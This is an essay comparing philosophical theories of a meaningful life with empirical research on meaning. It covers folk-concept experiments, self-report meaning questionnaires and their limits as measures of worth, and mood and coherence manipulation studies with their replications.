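A self-report could be wrong even on Hauskeller's theory, because a person who understands their own life perfectly might still answer from a passing mood. A cheerful person, for example, might rate a dull year too highly, although their experience of that year could not be mistaken.

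Such errors are easier to investigate than errors about worth. A researcher could trace the widow's money, watch what the father does after the tennis stops, and repeat the questionnaire some months later. None of this requires a view about which activities are worth doing, though the researcher would also need one if Wolf is right.

What a sincere high score leaves unknown therefore depends on the theory:

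| Theory | What makes a life meaningful | What a sincere high score leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Active, loving involvement with something of worth | Whether the object has enough worth, and whether the involvement achieves anything |
| Evers and van Smeden | Wholehearted pursuit of worthy projects | Whether the projects are worthy |
| Metz | Reason directed positively at fundamental conditions of human life | What the person's efforts changed, and whether they wronged anyone |
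| Smuts | The good the person causes | Effects the person never learns about |
| Bramble | The world being better in some way because the person existed | What would have happened without them |
| Stevenson | Benefit to others minus harm to others | The balance, including effects after death |
| Frankfurt | Devotion to what one loves | Whether the person really loves it |
| Svensson | Satisfaction of the desires that make someone who they are | Whether events satisfied those desires |
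| Calhoun | Valuing things one judges one has good reason to value | Whether the score reflects the person's considered judgment |
| Parmer | Becoming more fulfilled | Whether the activity benefits what the person cares about and still requires them to grow |
| Hauskeller | Experiencing one's life as meaningful | Whether the answer matches the experience |
| Martela | Satisfying the human desire to benefit others | Whether anyone benefited |
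| Vitrano | Living morally and being happy | Whether the person lived morally |

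## Experiments on what people count as a meaningful life

Much of the dispute among these theories is about how meaningful the lives of imaginary people are, such as the bitter Alice who manages the economy or a contented collector of rubber bands. Several researchers have run the kind of scientific test that Kukita recommended to Metz. They describe a fictional person and ask members of the public how meaningful that person's life is.

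People's answers in these experiments matter more to some philosophers than to others. The introduction to Wolf's book describes her approach as an "endoxic method", one that takes seriously what ordinary people say about wanting meaning in their lives. If most people use the word "meaning" quite differently from her, she has to explain the difference. Such a finding would be less of a problem for Stevenson, who accepts that Grumpy Cat may have had a very meaningful life.

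### Fulfillment, contribution, sense and morality

*The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2020) reports six experiments with 2,539 participants. In two of them, participants thought a life could be meaningful either because the person felt interested, engaged and fulfilled or because what the person did had value for others. They would presumably have judged that the imagined Mother Teresa who is bored by her work has a meaningful life, and that someone who loves what he does but helps nobody has one too.

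The next two experiments tested whether fulfillment still counts if the activity is senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In one, participants did not clearly prefer a life of wine connoisseurship to one of collecting rubber bands. In the other, which used a larger sample and a wider variety of stories, sensible activities made lives seem more meaningful, though by less than fulfillment did. In both experiments, participants rated fulfilled lives above unfulfilled ones, whether or not the activity made sense.

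The experiment with the wider range of stories deserves more weight, because a single pair of hobbies is a poor test. Participants may have thought little of wine connoisseurship, which benefits other people about as much as collecting rubber bands does. The weak effect also fits Calhoun's claim that people have no settled judgments about pastimes. But participants seem to think that loving a senseless task adds some meaning, which counts somewhat against Wolf's view.

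The last two experiments in Huang's *Whose Life is More Meaningful* (2020) tested the effect of morality, using immoral characters such as one who funded terrorist killings. Participants thought that good people had meaningful lives even without fulfillment, and that immoral people did not, even if they felt very fulfilled. Morality affected the ratings more than fulfillment did, but participants still rated a fulfilled immoral person's life as more meaningful than an unfulfilled one's.

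Some of the effect of morality on "meaningful" could come from a general reluctance to use favourable words about bad people, such as a terrorist's paymaster, and not from anything special about meaning. The evidence is mixed. *The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) used stories about people who mistreat outsiders with their own society's approval. For a large majority of participants, bad character made it much less likely that someone had a "good life" but had no effect on whether the person was happy or doing well, so people do not withhold every favourable word from bad people. But *Navigating Happiness and Meaning in Life* (Yang, 2025) describes experiments in which most adults, and children as young as four or five, denied that someone who felt good every day but was very mean to others was happy. The kind of wrongdoing may explain the difference.

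### Adding up or needing both

Prinzing and colleagues call their explanation the *independent-additive theory*. Fulfillment, contribution, sense and morality each raise or lower the meaning people see in a life, and the size of each effect does not depend on the others. On a hybrid theory, by contrast, the right attitude and a worthy object produce meaning only when combined.

Imagine an engineer who makes a city's water safer and loves the job, and a colleague who does equally useful work but finds it empty. Imagine also two men who spend their lives copying out the dictionary, one enthralled and the other bored. Suppose fulfillment is worth two points and contribution three, and that under a strict hybrid theory, only someone who has both gets any points.

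| Life | Additive model | Strict hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled engineer | 5 | 5 |
| Bored engineer | 3 | 0 |
| Fulfilled copyist | 2 | 0 |
| Bored copyist | 0 | 0 |

The additive model ranks all four lives, although the order of the middle two depends on the weights. The strict hybrid theory puts the fulfilled engineer first and the other three tied for last. Under a milder hybrid theory, the middle two might have a little meaning, so the best test is how much meaning fulfillment adds in each job. Under the additive model it adds two points to either life, whereas under any hybrid theory it should add more to the engineer's life than to the copyist's.

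The same arithmetic can explain the results about villains. If gross immorality subtracts six points, a fulfilled villain who helps nobody scores −4 and a bored one scores −6. Neither life counts as meaningful, but the fulfilled one ranks higher. This large subtraction resembles what philosophers call anti-meaning. On this account, fulfillment is not always enough to make a life meaningful in ordinary judgment, because something bad can outweigh it.

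Huang's master's thesis at the University of Chicago provides real ratings of four lives, though it varied personal benefit instead of fulfillment. Ninety-six Americans read about four men whose activities brought them either high or low benefits in "wealth, social recognition, and personal growth", and did either a lot or little to help other people and solve social problems. They then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that each man's life was meaningful:

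| Man | Benefit to himself | Benefit to society | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | High | High | 6.11 |
| James | Low | High | 5.83 |
| Robert | High | Low | 4.21 |
| Michael | Low | Low | 3.53 |

Personal benefit raised a man's rating by 0.28 points if he also helped society and by 0.68 points if he did not. An additive model predicts equal gains, while a model in which each benefit depends on the other predicts a larger gain for the man who helped society. His gain was smaller, but his rating was already close to the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

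These ratings do not refute Wolf. Readers learned that James gained little wealth, recognition or growth, but not how he felt about what he did. They may well have assumed that a man who spends most of his time helping others for so little reward cares about those he helps. If so, James meets both of Wolf's conditions, and she would expect his rating to be high.

Averages can also fit the additive theory when no participant adds contribution and fulfillment. Suppose half the participants care only about contribution and award six points for it, while the other half care only about fulfillment and award four. The averages for the engineers and the copyists would then be 5, 3, 2 and 0, exactly as in the additive column. This could easily happen if some people take "How meaningful is his life?" to mean how meaningful it is *to him*, and others take it to be about what he achieves. The averages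 would still count against the idea that most people are strict hybrid theorists, because such people would see no meaning in the enthralled copyist's life.

Prinzing and colleagues say that their findings conflict with the main philosophical theories, because each theory either counts only one kind of factor or requires both. That is true of Wolf's and Smuts's theories. Metz's and Bramble's are closer to ordinary opinion, because in both, enthusiasm can add meaning but isn't required, though neither matches the experiments completely.

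### Success and the order of events

Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, took their hypotheses from philosophers, drawing on Wolf for their first study. Participants attributed more meaning to the lives of people who were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. This suggests that ordinary people think success adds meaning to a life, a point that Wolf's lectures left unclear.

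The second study tested an objection to Wolf from Antti Kauppinen, who thinks the meaning of a life depends partly on its *narrative shape*, the way its parts fit together over time. Participants' ratings depended on the order of events and on whether the life formed a coherent whole, not just on what it contained. This supports Metz's clause about a life's story.

The shape of a life also complicates the additive theory. Two people could have the same total amounts of fulfillment and contribution, yet one life could seem more meaningful because they came in a better order. Prinzing and colleagues allow that there may be factors they did not test, and shape could be one. But shape depends on how the other factors are arranged, so the same achievement might count for more in one life than in another.

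### Jobs, advice and a Dutch survey

Other studies confirm that contribution matters a great deal. Before writing the four stories, Huang asked 94 Americans to rate 15 jobs, from doctor to drug dealer. A job's benefit to society predicted how meaningful people found it much more strongly than its benefit to the worker did (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.17). The two benefits predicted happiness about equally well. So people do not treat a meaningful life as simply a pleasant one.

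In a third study, participants gave advice to a person who wanted either more meaning or more happiness. About 54% of the suggestions for finding meaning involved helping others, compared with 29% of those for finding happiness. Yang, who supervised the thesis, reports the same pattern in a later paper with Huang (2023).

In January 2026, a much larger study, *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich, 2026), surveyed 2,608 working-age people from a panel that represents the Dutch population. It first asked them what they found important for a meaningful life, and used a language model to sort the answers into themes. Helping others came up in 53% of answers and contributing to society in 43%. Only 13% mentioned enjoyment and good experiences.

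Each respondent then rated three fictional 40-year-olds whose circumstances varied at random. The average rating for meaning was about 7. Working in healthcare raised it by 0.67 points compared with industrial production, and working in education by 0.60. Being strongly dedicated to the job, instead of working mainly to earn a living, added 0.58, and having two children added 0.30. Higher income made the fictional people seem happier but had no detectable effect on ratings of meaning.

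Useful work and devotion to work therefore both count, by similar amounts. However, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each characteristic and did not examine whether dedication adds more in a hospital than in a bank. That comparison would help decide between an additive model and a hybrid one, and the sample is large enough to make it fairly precise.

### What a majority can settle

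These experiments can show what people mean by "meaningful", or at least what they look for when they apply the word to someone else. They give philosophers a reason not to define meaning as a feeling and then claim to describe the ordinary concept. But the experiments cannot show which theory is true. If nothing has worth apart from what people value, as many subjectivists suspect, most people may be looking for something that does not exist. Stevenson could also say that participants who give the copyist credit for his enthusiasm are confusing meaning with fulfillment.

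The Dutch ratings are a further reason for caution because they depended on who was judging. Parents gave children about twice as much weight as people without children did. When the fictional person was a man, male respondents thought children added 0.47 points of meaning to his life, and female respondents 0.15. Parents may know something that other people don't, or they may be defending their own choices. Combining everyone's ratings would not show which, and the result would change with the share of parents in the sample.

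Evidence from other parts of the world would also help, because Huang's participants lived in the United States and Berendsen's in the Netherlands. Both are rich countries where many people may share the outlook that Haidt found in Wolf's examples.

### Other people's lives and one's own

People seem to use different criteria when the question is about their own experience. In *Lay beliefs about meaning in life*, Heintzelman, Mohideen and colleagues (2020) asked 1,719 people in eight countries, most of them in college settings, how much six things influenced their own experience of meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, social relationships averaged 4.56 and happiness 4.45. Self-acceptance and growth ranked third and personal goals fourth. Helping others ranked fifth, at 4.03, ahead of only religious faith.

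This does not prove that people hold others to a higher standard than themselves. A rating of 4.03 is still high, and close relationships involve much helping. The Dutch respondents put helping first when asked what they themselves found important. A better explanation is that one survey covered what a life with meaning requires, while the other covered what makes a person experience meaning.

In another part of Heintzelman's research, 103 Americans answered a standard questionnaire on felt meaning that had been reworded to describe the average person, with items such as "The average person understands his or her life's meaning". They gave the average person 3.76 out of 7 and themselves 4.54, and 71% rated their own lives higher. A separate group of 316 was asked simply how meaningful the average person's life was in 2012, the year of the survey, and gave an average rating of 5.41. The groups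 and answer scales differed, so the gap between 3.76 and 5.41 is only suggestive, but we would expect it if people think a life can be quite meaningful even when the person living it has not worked out its meaning.

The questionnaire items ask whether respondents understand their life's meaning or have a clear purpose. They do not ask whether respondents have helped anyone, succeeded at anything or done serious wrong, all of which people consider when they judge how meaningful a stranger's life is. Some survey researchers have left these things out deliberately. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of survey findings, argues that no one can measure how much good a life does beyond itself. It therefore studies only people's appraisals of their own lives, and avoids using "meaning" on its own because the word suggests a wider objective worth.

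Self-reports may still reflect contribution indirectly. When Berendsen and colleagues asked respondents to rate their own lives from 0 to 10, healthcare workers reported 0.38 points more meaning than industrial workers in similar circumstances, and education workers reported 0.30 points more. The researchers conclude that society's view of a meaningful life matches people's own experience. This gives some support to using such scores, although people drawn to healthcare may differ in other ways, and workers may have learned from others that their jobs are meaningful.

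Believing that they are contributing may also be enough to give people a feeling of meaning. In an experiment that Yang describes, people found a simple photo-identification task more meaningful when the researchers presented it as helping to fight a pandemic than when they presented it as a way to earn a small reward. A man who funds killings because he thinks he is saving his people could get the same feeling from his belief, even though the participants in Prinzing's experiments would deny that his life was meaningful.

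Fuhrer's *A Quest for a Meaningful Life* proposes that psychologists add impact to the usual dimensions of purpose, coherence and significance. That would bring questionnaires closer to the way people judge others, but respondents would still be estimating their own impact, so a woman who treats the sick with leeches would score high if she believed she was helping them.

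## What meaning questionnaires measure

The woman who harms her patients with leeches would also score high on existing questionnaires. Psychologists designed these to measure how people experience their lives, and later authors tried to remove items that favoured one way of living over another. This made the questionnaires better measures of felt meaning, but left no items that could reveal a mistake like hers.

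### From the Purpose in Life test to ten statements

Crumbaugh and Maholick published the Purpose in Life test in 1964 to measure a condition described by the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who thought that people without meaning in their lives become apathetic, bored and aimless. Respondents rate themselves on 20 items, each a seven-point scale between two opposites. *Measuring Meaning in Life* (Morgan and Farsides, 2009) gives the example of a scale on which life seems anywhere from "completely routine" to "always exciting". Other items concern whether daily tasks are boring or pleasant and whether the respondent has seriously considered suicide.

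A man nursing a dying friend might lose points on several of these items, though Wolf thinks such work can be deeply fulfilling. The test was also hard to distinguish from a test of mood. In earlier studies, its scores correlated at .78 with positive emotion and −.78 with negative emotion, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none.

Critics also thought the test had particular values built into it, such as excitement and responsibility. Morgan and Farsides dropped one of its items from their own questionnaire because it seemed to favour Protestant values.

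Steger, Frazier and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (2006). They wrote 83 statements that avoided mentioning good or bad moods, tested them on students, and kept ten. Five measure the *presence of meaning*, or how meaningful a person's life feels now, and five measure the search for it. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as meaningful.

To check that the questionnaire was neutral, the researchers had students rank ten values by importance. The rankings barely correlated with the presence scores (.04 for power and .06 for benevolence), so students who cared most about power felt about as much meaning as those who cared most about being kind. This is a good result for a neutral measure of an experience, but it would be strange for a measure of meaningfulness on Wolf's or Metz's theory, where it matters what a person is devoted to. However,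 a student's ranking of values is only weak evidence of how they live.

### Scoring one set of answers

People are asked to answer "as truthfully and accurately as you can" and to remember that "there are no right or wrong answers". These requests are consistent if the answers describe an experience, because people can describe an experience inaccurately even though there is no correct experience to have. Each answer is a number from 1 ("absolutely untrue") to 7 ("absolutely true").

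Suppose the woman with the leeches gives these answers to the five statements about the presence of meaning:

| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I understand my life's meaning. | 6 | 6 |
| My life has a clear sense of purpose. | 7 | 7 |
| I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful. | 6 | 6 |
| I have discovered a satisfying life purpose. | 7 | 7 |
| My life has no clear purpose. | 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

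The last statement is negative, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 8. Her total is 32 out of 35, an average of 6.4 per statement. The students in the original studies averaged about 24.

She has answered honestly, and most of her answers are true in one sense. Her life has a clear purpose, to cure the sick. A doctor whose patients recover could give the same five answers and get the same score.

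### Reliability, stability and the guesses of friends

Steger and colleagues then tested whether the presence scores measured felt meaning well. They first checked whether answers to the five statements were consistent with one another, using a statistic called alpha, which has a maximum of 1. The alphas were between .81 and .86, which is good for such a short scale.

Seventy students took the questionnaire twice, a month apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at .70, so students who scored high the first time usually did so again, though some scores shifted.

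Each of these students asked at least three people who knew them well to fill in the questionnaire about them. The informants' answers correlated .28 with the students' first scores and .39 with their second. Squaring these correlations shows that the informants' answers could account for only about 8% to 15% of the variation in the students' scores. Agreement was higher for the Purpose in Life test, at .43, but that test also overlapped much more with measures of life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism. Informants may find it easier to tell whether someone is cheerful than whether their life feels meaningful to them.

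The sample was small, and fewer than half of the 149 people who began this part of the research returned enough reports to be included. Still, the results reasonably support using the questionnaire to measure felt meaning. They are not evidence about worth, because a sincere Onoda could have given consistent, stable answers that his comrades easily predicted.

### Coherence, purpose and mattering

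Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning is about mattering*, point out that three of the five statements mention purpose, while "I understand my life's meaning" is partly about coherence. If researchers use this scale to test whether purpose makes life feel meaningful, any link they find will partly reflect the scale's own questions about purpose.

Newer questionnaires measure the facets of felt meaning separately. King and Hicks give examples of the items:

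- **Coherence:** "Looking at my life as a whole, things seem clear to me."
- **Purpose:** "I have certain life goals that compel me to keep going."
- **Significance, or mattering:** "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters."

Costin and Vignoles measured the sense of mattering, purpose and coherence separately in 168 students and 442 online participants, and questioned them again a month later. In both groups, a sense of mattering predicted how meaningful people later judged their lives to be, but a sense of purpose or coherence did not. This suggests that people consider whether they matter to something beyond themselves when they judge their own lives, which is closer to the philosophers' concerns than a good mood is.

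But the items on mattering are a poor guide to whether a person matters in the sense philosophers mean. Costin and Vignoles's scale, reprinted in Baylor University's *Full Scale Meaning in Life* (2024), includes the statement "My existence is not significant in the grand scheme of things". A modest nurse who has saved hundreds of lives might agree and lose points. Wolf, Metz and Smuts could all call her life very meaningful, since none of them requires a life to make a difference to the universe. A cult leader might strongly disagree with the statement and gain points. King and Hicks report that narcissism appears to go with higher scores on all three facets.

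In *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, Martela and Steger (2023) separate two ideas that the other scales combine. *Mattering* is the value of one's life to the world, and *significance* is its value to oneself. Someone may doubt that anyone will remember them in a thousand years but still find life well worth living. In a study of 336 people, the two overlapped but were partly distinct, and Martela and Steger suggest treating them as two parts of one dimension.

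Morgan and Farsides tried the item "My life is worthwhile", which comes even closer to the philosophers' question. An objectivist would regard this as a claim about worth that could be false. But respondents score higher for believing it, and the psychologist scoring the scale does not check whether it is true.

### Longer lives and better lives

High scores are associated with many good outcomes. King and Hicks's review lists lower risks of cardiovascular disease, disability and Alzheimer's disease, as well as longer life. Many of the studies followed people over time, so the scores came before the outcomes. *Reflections on the Scientific Study of Meaning in Life* (Schlegel and Hicks, 2016) cites one in which people's reports of purpose predicted who would die over the following decade or so.

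Such findings show that the scores contain real information about people, but they don't establish that the scores track how worthwhile a life is. The scores would predict health if they tracked worth and worthwhile lives were healthier, but they could also predict it for other reasons. People who feel they have something to live for may exercise more, eat better and cope better with stress, whether or not they are right about its value. Early illness may also make life feel less meaningful before a doctor has diagnosed it. King and Hicks add that researchers have rarely separated the effect of meaning from those of good mood, optimism and other kinds of well-being.

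The outcomes are also mostly benefits to the person who answers the questionnaire. A sense of mission could help a tyrant live longer, but on Smuts's theory this would probably make his life worse because he would have more time to do harm. Onoda lived to 91, but his long life isn't evidence that his post was worth defending.

To show that questionnaire scores track how worthwhile a life is, a researcher would need a separate measure of worth to compare them with. Health could be that measure only if a worthwhile life were the same thing as a healthy one, and none of the philosophers' theories equates the two.

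### Why most people score high

In *Life Is Pretty Meaningful* (2014), Heintzelman and King collected average scores from published research. Of 122 averages for the presence of meaning, only 10 were below the scale's midpoint, and the overall average was 4.56 out of 7. Only one study using the Purpose in Life test had an average below that test's midpoint. Even people in great difficulty tended to score above the midpoint, including 21 hospitalized alcoholics (4.47) and 25 critically ill patients (5.73).

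The Gallup poll with the 91% average covered 137,678 people. Even in the lowest-scoring places, which included Hong Kong, Japan and France, more than 60% said their lives had purpose or meaning. Heintzelman and King quote Gallup's question as "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?", whereas King and Hicks quote it as "Does your life have a special purpose or meaning?" The first version is about a feeling and the second is about a fact, but psychologists have treated the answers as evidence about the same experience.

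Ed Diener and Shigehiro Oishi analysed the poll and concluded that residents of poor nations have more meaning in life than residents of wealthy ones. Malawi and Sierra Leone were among the countries where at least 90% said yes, but so was the United States. Among individuals, however, King and Hicks report that people of higher socioeconomic status tend to find their lives more meaningful. Neither comparison shows who leads the more meaningful lives, since the poll did not establish whether anyone's answer was right.

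Whether 91% is a plausible figure for meaningfulness depends on the theory of meaning. Bramble thinks that almost every human life is meaningful, so the figure might be too low for him. Metz sets such a high standard for a life that is meaningful on balance that it is hard to believe nine people in ten meet it.

Heintzelman and King expected readers to distrust such high scores. They reply that if 90% of people said they were depressed, nobody would dismiss the finding because it came from a questionnaire. They add that psychologists cannot trust the scores when they predict health and then reject them for being too high. This is persuasive about felt meaning, which people experience just as they experience depression. But the comparison doesn't support taking people's word about the worth of what they do.

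### The psychologists' position

Most psychologists in this field would not be troubled by that limit, because they set out to measure an experience. Costin and Vignoles cite Wolf's book and say that most psychological research has avoided the debate about objective criteria by studying people's own judgments, whose basis may or may not match what philosophers propose. In discussing the items on mattering, King and Hicks ask how anyone could know whether their life will have a lasting impact. They answer that the point is "not whether ratings reflect reality" but whether they reflect the person's own assessment.

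How a person's life feels to them is an important subject. A doctor treating a suicidal patient needs to know this, and a correct theory of worth would be no substitute. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire was never presented as a measure of the objective components of meaning, so it would be unfair to criticize it for leaving them out. But it would be a mistake to use its scores as if they measured those components.

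Schlegel and Hicks go further than most of their colleagues in saying that the difference between subjective and objective meaning may be the most important unanswered question in the field. They do not try to settle it, but they concede that studying only people's subjective experience gives an incomplete understanding of meaning in life. They also defend the subjective approach with the example of a career in journalism, which one person finds meaningful and another can't imagine finding fulfilling. They argue that people have to decide for themselves because society has no agreed standard for who is right. Wolf could accept that the two people should choose different careers and still ask whether the journalist's reporting is any good.

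In *Meaning in life research*, St Quinton and Trafimow (2025) raise a different problem, which applies even if the scores are only meant to measure experience. Psychologists' theories are about felt meaning, which nobody can observe directly, so they rely on questionnaire answers. Linking the answers to felt meaning requires what they call *auxiliary assumptions*, for example that people answer candidly and understand "purposeful" and "meaningful" in the same way. If a study fails to find that felt meaning affects health, either the theory or one of these assumptions might be wrong. A successful prediction might also be due to a faulty assumption.

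St Quinton and Trafimow give reasons to doubt some of the assumptions behind these questionnaires. People may feel that they ought to have a meaningful life, or be uncomfortable admitting that they don't, and so raise their scores. Steger and colleagues found no relationship between presence scores and a general measure of the wish to look good (a correlation of −.08), which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. In another study that St Quinton and Trafimow cite, ordinary people did not associate meaning in life with comprehension or significance, two of the three facets that psychologists use. Schlegel and Hicks add that some people have never wondered whether their lives have meaning, and the questionnaires give them no way to say so.

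St Quinton and Trafimow say they are not criticizing earlier research, and their argument is about whether questionnaire answers reflect felt meaning. But anyone who used the scores to judge how meaningful people's lives really are would also have to assume that people who feel their lives are meaningful are usually right. Better wording and more candid answers would not make that assumption true.

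### Asking other people

Schlegel and Hicks recommend adding three kinds of evidence to self-reports: the views of informants, observations of behaviour, and life outcomes such as a person's occupation. They take the list from a personality textbook, whose author argues that each kind of evidence is imperfect but that together they give a more accurate picture of a person.

Steger and colleagues had already used informants, but told them to answer as they thought the student would. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that people can predict their friends' answers. Schlegel and Hicks suggest a more useful method, in which informants give their own view of how meaningful the person's life is. In their example, Jane rates the life of her roommate, Joe. She knows less about it than he does but may be less biased. Schlegel and Hicks think researchers can assume some accuracy if several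 informants agree.

Agreement among informants is weak evidence if they share the same mistake, as a cult member's friends might if they all belong to the cult. It also matters who chooses the informants. The students in the 2006 research picked their own, mostly friends and relatives. If Onoda had done the same, he might have chosen his former commander and his brother, and the researcher would not have heard from the islanders of Lubang.

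A researcher could learn much more by choosing informants more carefully and asking them about facts. On Wolf's theory, members of the crossword club could say whether the retired teacher's puzzles are any good and whether she has helped beginners. Their opinion on whether crosswords deserve so much of her life may be better informed than most, but it would not settle the question. On Metz's theory, the evening-class teacher's former students could say what learning to read changed for them, and the student in the fundraising appeal could say whether she felt free to refuse.

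On Smuts's theory, informants are useful only if they know what good or harm a person has caused. George Bailey's neighbours know this, but patients treated with leeches and people kept healthy by a water engineer may not.

### Watching what people do

Schlegel and Hicks say that researchers have rarely used behaviour to study meaning in life. They want to know, for example, whether people who report high meaning talk less about themselves or are more likely to help someone in need.

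Observing people would reveal some things that questionnaires miss. Wolf requires active involvement, and a diary or a recording could show that a man who says he lives for his garden hardly ever goes into it. Metz requires a substantial use of reason, so how carefully the teacher plans her lessons would matter. A recording might also show her interrupting some students more than others, which could be a sign of prejudice.

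But behaviour can look impressive when the activity achieves nothing, as when a man shows great discipline by copying out the dictionary for ten hours a day. An observer also can't always distinguish love from duty. The bitter Alice and a colleague who loves the job might manage the economy in exactly the same way, yet Wolf would judge their lives very differently. The researcher would do better to ask them whether they love the work.

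On Smuts's theory, an observer would need to follow the effects of people's actions. Someone who recorded only acts of helping would include treatment with leeches, whether or not it did the patient any good. St Quinton and Trafimow's warning also applies to observations, which need auxiliary assumptions just as questionnaires do. They mention research that used membership of organizations as a sign of social connection, although a person can belong to several clubs and have no friends in any of them.

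The behaviours that distinguish people who report high meaning would also be a poor test of meaning, because researchers would have selected them for agreeing with self-reports. If devoted members of a cult scored high and spent hours recruiting others, recruiting might be counted as a sign of a meaningful life. Looking for these behaviours is still a sensible way to study how felt meaning affects what people do.

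### Occupations and arrest records

Life outcomes are facts about a person, such as their job, income, health, children and arrest record. Schlegel and Hicks suggest that being a social worker might indicate a meaningful life, whereas socioeconomic status might be less relevant.

Of their three suggestions, this one comes closest to measuring worth, because it does not depend on how social workers feel. It also requires researchers to decide in advance that social work is worth doing. Many people would agree, as the Dutch ratings of healthcare and education suggest. But that decision comes from a view about value, not from the employment records, so psychologists who adopted this suggestion would give up the neutrality that Steger and colleagues worked to achieve.

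Occupation is also a crude measure of how meaningful one person's life is. On Smuts's theory, it might indicate how much good social workers do on average, but it doesn't distinguish one who protects children from one who ignores signs of abuse. Metz would want to know how skilfully and respectfully each of them works. On Wolf's theory, the job might show that a social worker has something worthwhile to love, but not that she still loves it when she is exhausted.

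Arrest records are even harder to interpret. They might reveal serious wrongdoing that a person would leave out of a questionnaire, but they would also count against Nelson Mandela, whom the apartheid government imprisoned for the work that Metz uses as a model of a meaningful life. A researcher would have to find out what each person had done and whether the law was just.

Schlegel and Hicks hope that the different measures will converge. Convergence is good evidence when all the measures are of the same thing. But a high score from a woman whose patients are dying does not conflict with the death records, because her score concerns her experience and the records concern what she has done. An average of the two would describe neither. On Wolf's theory, a researcher should report both results separately, while on Smuts's theory a researcher could leave out the questionnaire.

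### Can anyone measure the objective component?

Many of the facts that bear on a life's wider good are measurable, although *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* claims that no one can measure that good.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people treated with leeches died, compared with 200 of 1,000 equally ill people who had no treatment. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the treatment killed about 100 people. The woman and her patients may not have suspected this. Wolf, Metz and Smuts would all have a reason to think less well of her life's work, since Wolf and Metz think that success matters and Smuts counts the harm directly. Her self-report would miss this part of the objective component, but ordinary medical research could measure it.

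Other facts are measurable in principle but unavailable when a researcher needs them. Nobody can yet observe what effects the evening-class teacher's methods will have after her death. Researchers would also find it difficult to establish what would have happened without her, though they could get some idea by comparing her students with people on the waiting list.

Observation cannot settle how to weigh the facts against each other. Suppose the woman with the leeches also wrote songs that thousands of people loved. A researcher could count the deaths and the listeners, but the counts would not show how many listeners make up for a death, or whether any number could. Neither Smuts nor Wolf has a formula for this. Researchers could publish a set of weights and show how the results change under different ones. Their total would then measure worth according to a stated theory, and someone who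 rejected the theory would have no reason to accept the total.

If Frankfurt is right that nothing is important apart from what people care about, even perfect information about effects would not measure worth. The 100 deaths would be just as real, but they would be important only if someone cared about them, and medical research cannot settle whether he is right.

Some lives can be compared without assigning weights to the components of meaning. For example, two healers might be equally devoted to their patients, equally honest and equally talented as songwriters, and each score 32 out of 35 on a meaning questionnaire, but one heals her patients while the other unknowingly kills many of hers. Anyone who accepts that healing the sick is worthwhile can conclude that the first healer's life has more meaning, without knowing how much more. The same method could not rank the first healer against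 a great composer, or show whether the retired teacher spends too much time on crosswords.

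## Experiments that raise felt meaning without changing the life

The two healers had the same score but very different lives. Psychologists have also tried to produce different scores from similar lives. They assign people to groups at random, so the lives in each group should be about equally worthwhile on average. They then spend a few minutes cheering up one group, or showing it photographs in a sensible order, and ask everyone how meaningful their lives are. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from those few minutes.

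### A good mood

In *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (2006), King, Hicks and colleagues had 194 first-year students read one of three stories and write about it for three minutes. In the cheerful story, the reader finds a lost child in a park, returns her to her parents and becomes a hero. In the distressing one, the reader runs a yellow light on the way to a job interview and kills a baby in another car. The third story describes a student's plans for the day. The students then rated their own lives on statements such as "My personal existence is very purposeful and meaningful".

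Before the ratings, half of the students read a warning that moods can affect how people think about their lives and that the story might have influenced their own mood. Students who read the cheerful story without the warning rated their lives as more meaningful than did every other group except the one that read the neutral story with the warning. The natural explanation is that people treat a good mood as evidence that their lives are going well, and stop doing so when they learn that something else may have caused it.

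The choice of story had a small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This effect would narrowly miss statistical significance on the usual test, although the effect of the warning would reach it. The distressing story hardly worsened anyone's mood, so the experiment could not show whether a bad mood makes life feel less meaningful.

In another of their experiments, 42 students watched a screen on which 50 words flashed up for a fiftieth of a second each. Those who saw words such as "happy" and "jovial" then averaged 14.25 out of 21 on three statements about meaning, compared with 11.34 for those who saw words such as "hubcap". The two groups' moods did not differ. The gap is large for such a slight cause, and with so few students it is probably an overestimate.

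According to King and Hicks, other experiments have also raised felt meaning by having people listen to happy music, read newspaper comic strips or write about an imaginary accomplishment. The last is the most interesting for a theory such as Wolf's or Metz's, because an imaginary accomplishment helps nobody.

### Trees, words and fonts

If life feels meaningful partly because it makes sense, then looking at things that make sense might raise felt meaning. Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013), in *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, tested this with photographs of trees. Some participants saw 16 photographs in the order of the seasons, and others saw them in random order. In one experiment, a third group saw the seasons in a repeating but unnatural order. The participants' only task was to judge the contrast and main colour of each picture.

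Participants who saw a pattern reported more meaning in their lives. In the three-group experiment, which had 137 participants, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to moderate. Two further experiments used sets of three words, some of them linked by a common word. For example, "coin", "quick" and "spoon" can all go with "silver", while "coin", "big" and "tennis" have no such link. People who saw the linked words reported more meaning, even though nobody had told them about the links.

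The effect in these experiments may not exist, though if it does, they are excellent examples of felt meaning rising while the life stays the same. In *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016) repeated one experiment of each kind with the original materials and larger samples, after publicly committing to a method of analysis. Among 478 people who looked at the trees, those who saw a pattern averaged about 4.74 out of 7 and those who saw a random order averaged 4.64, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Among 291 people who saw the words, those with the linked sets scored slightly lower than the others. Three earlier, less formal attempts by members of the same team had also failed.

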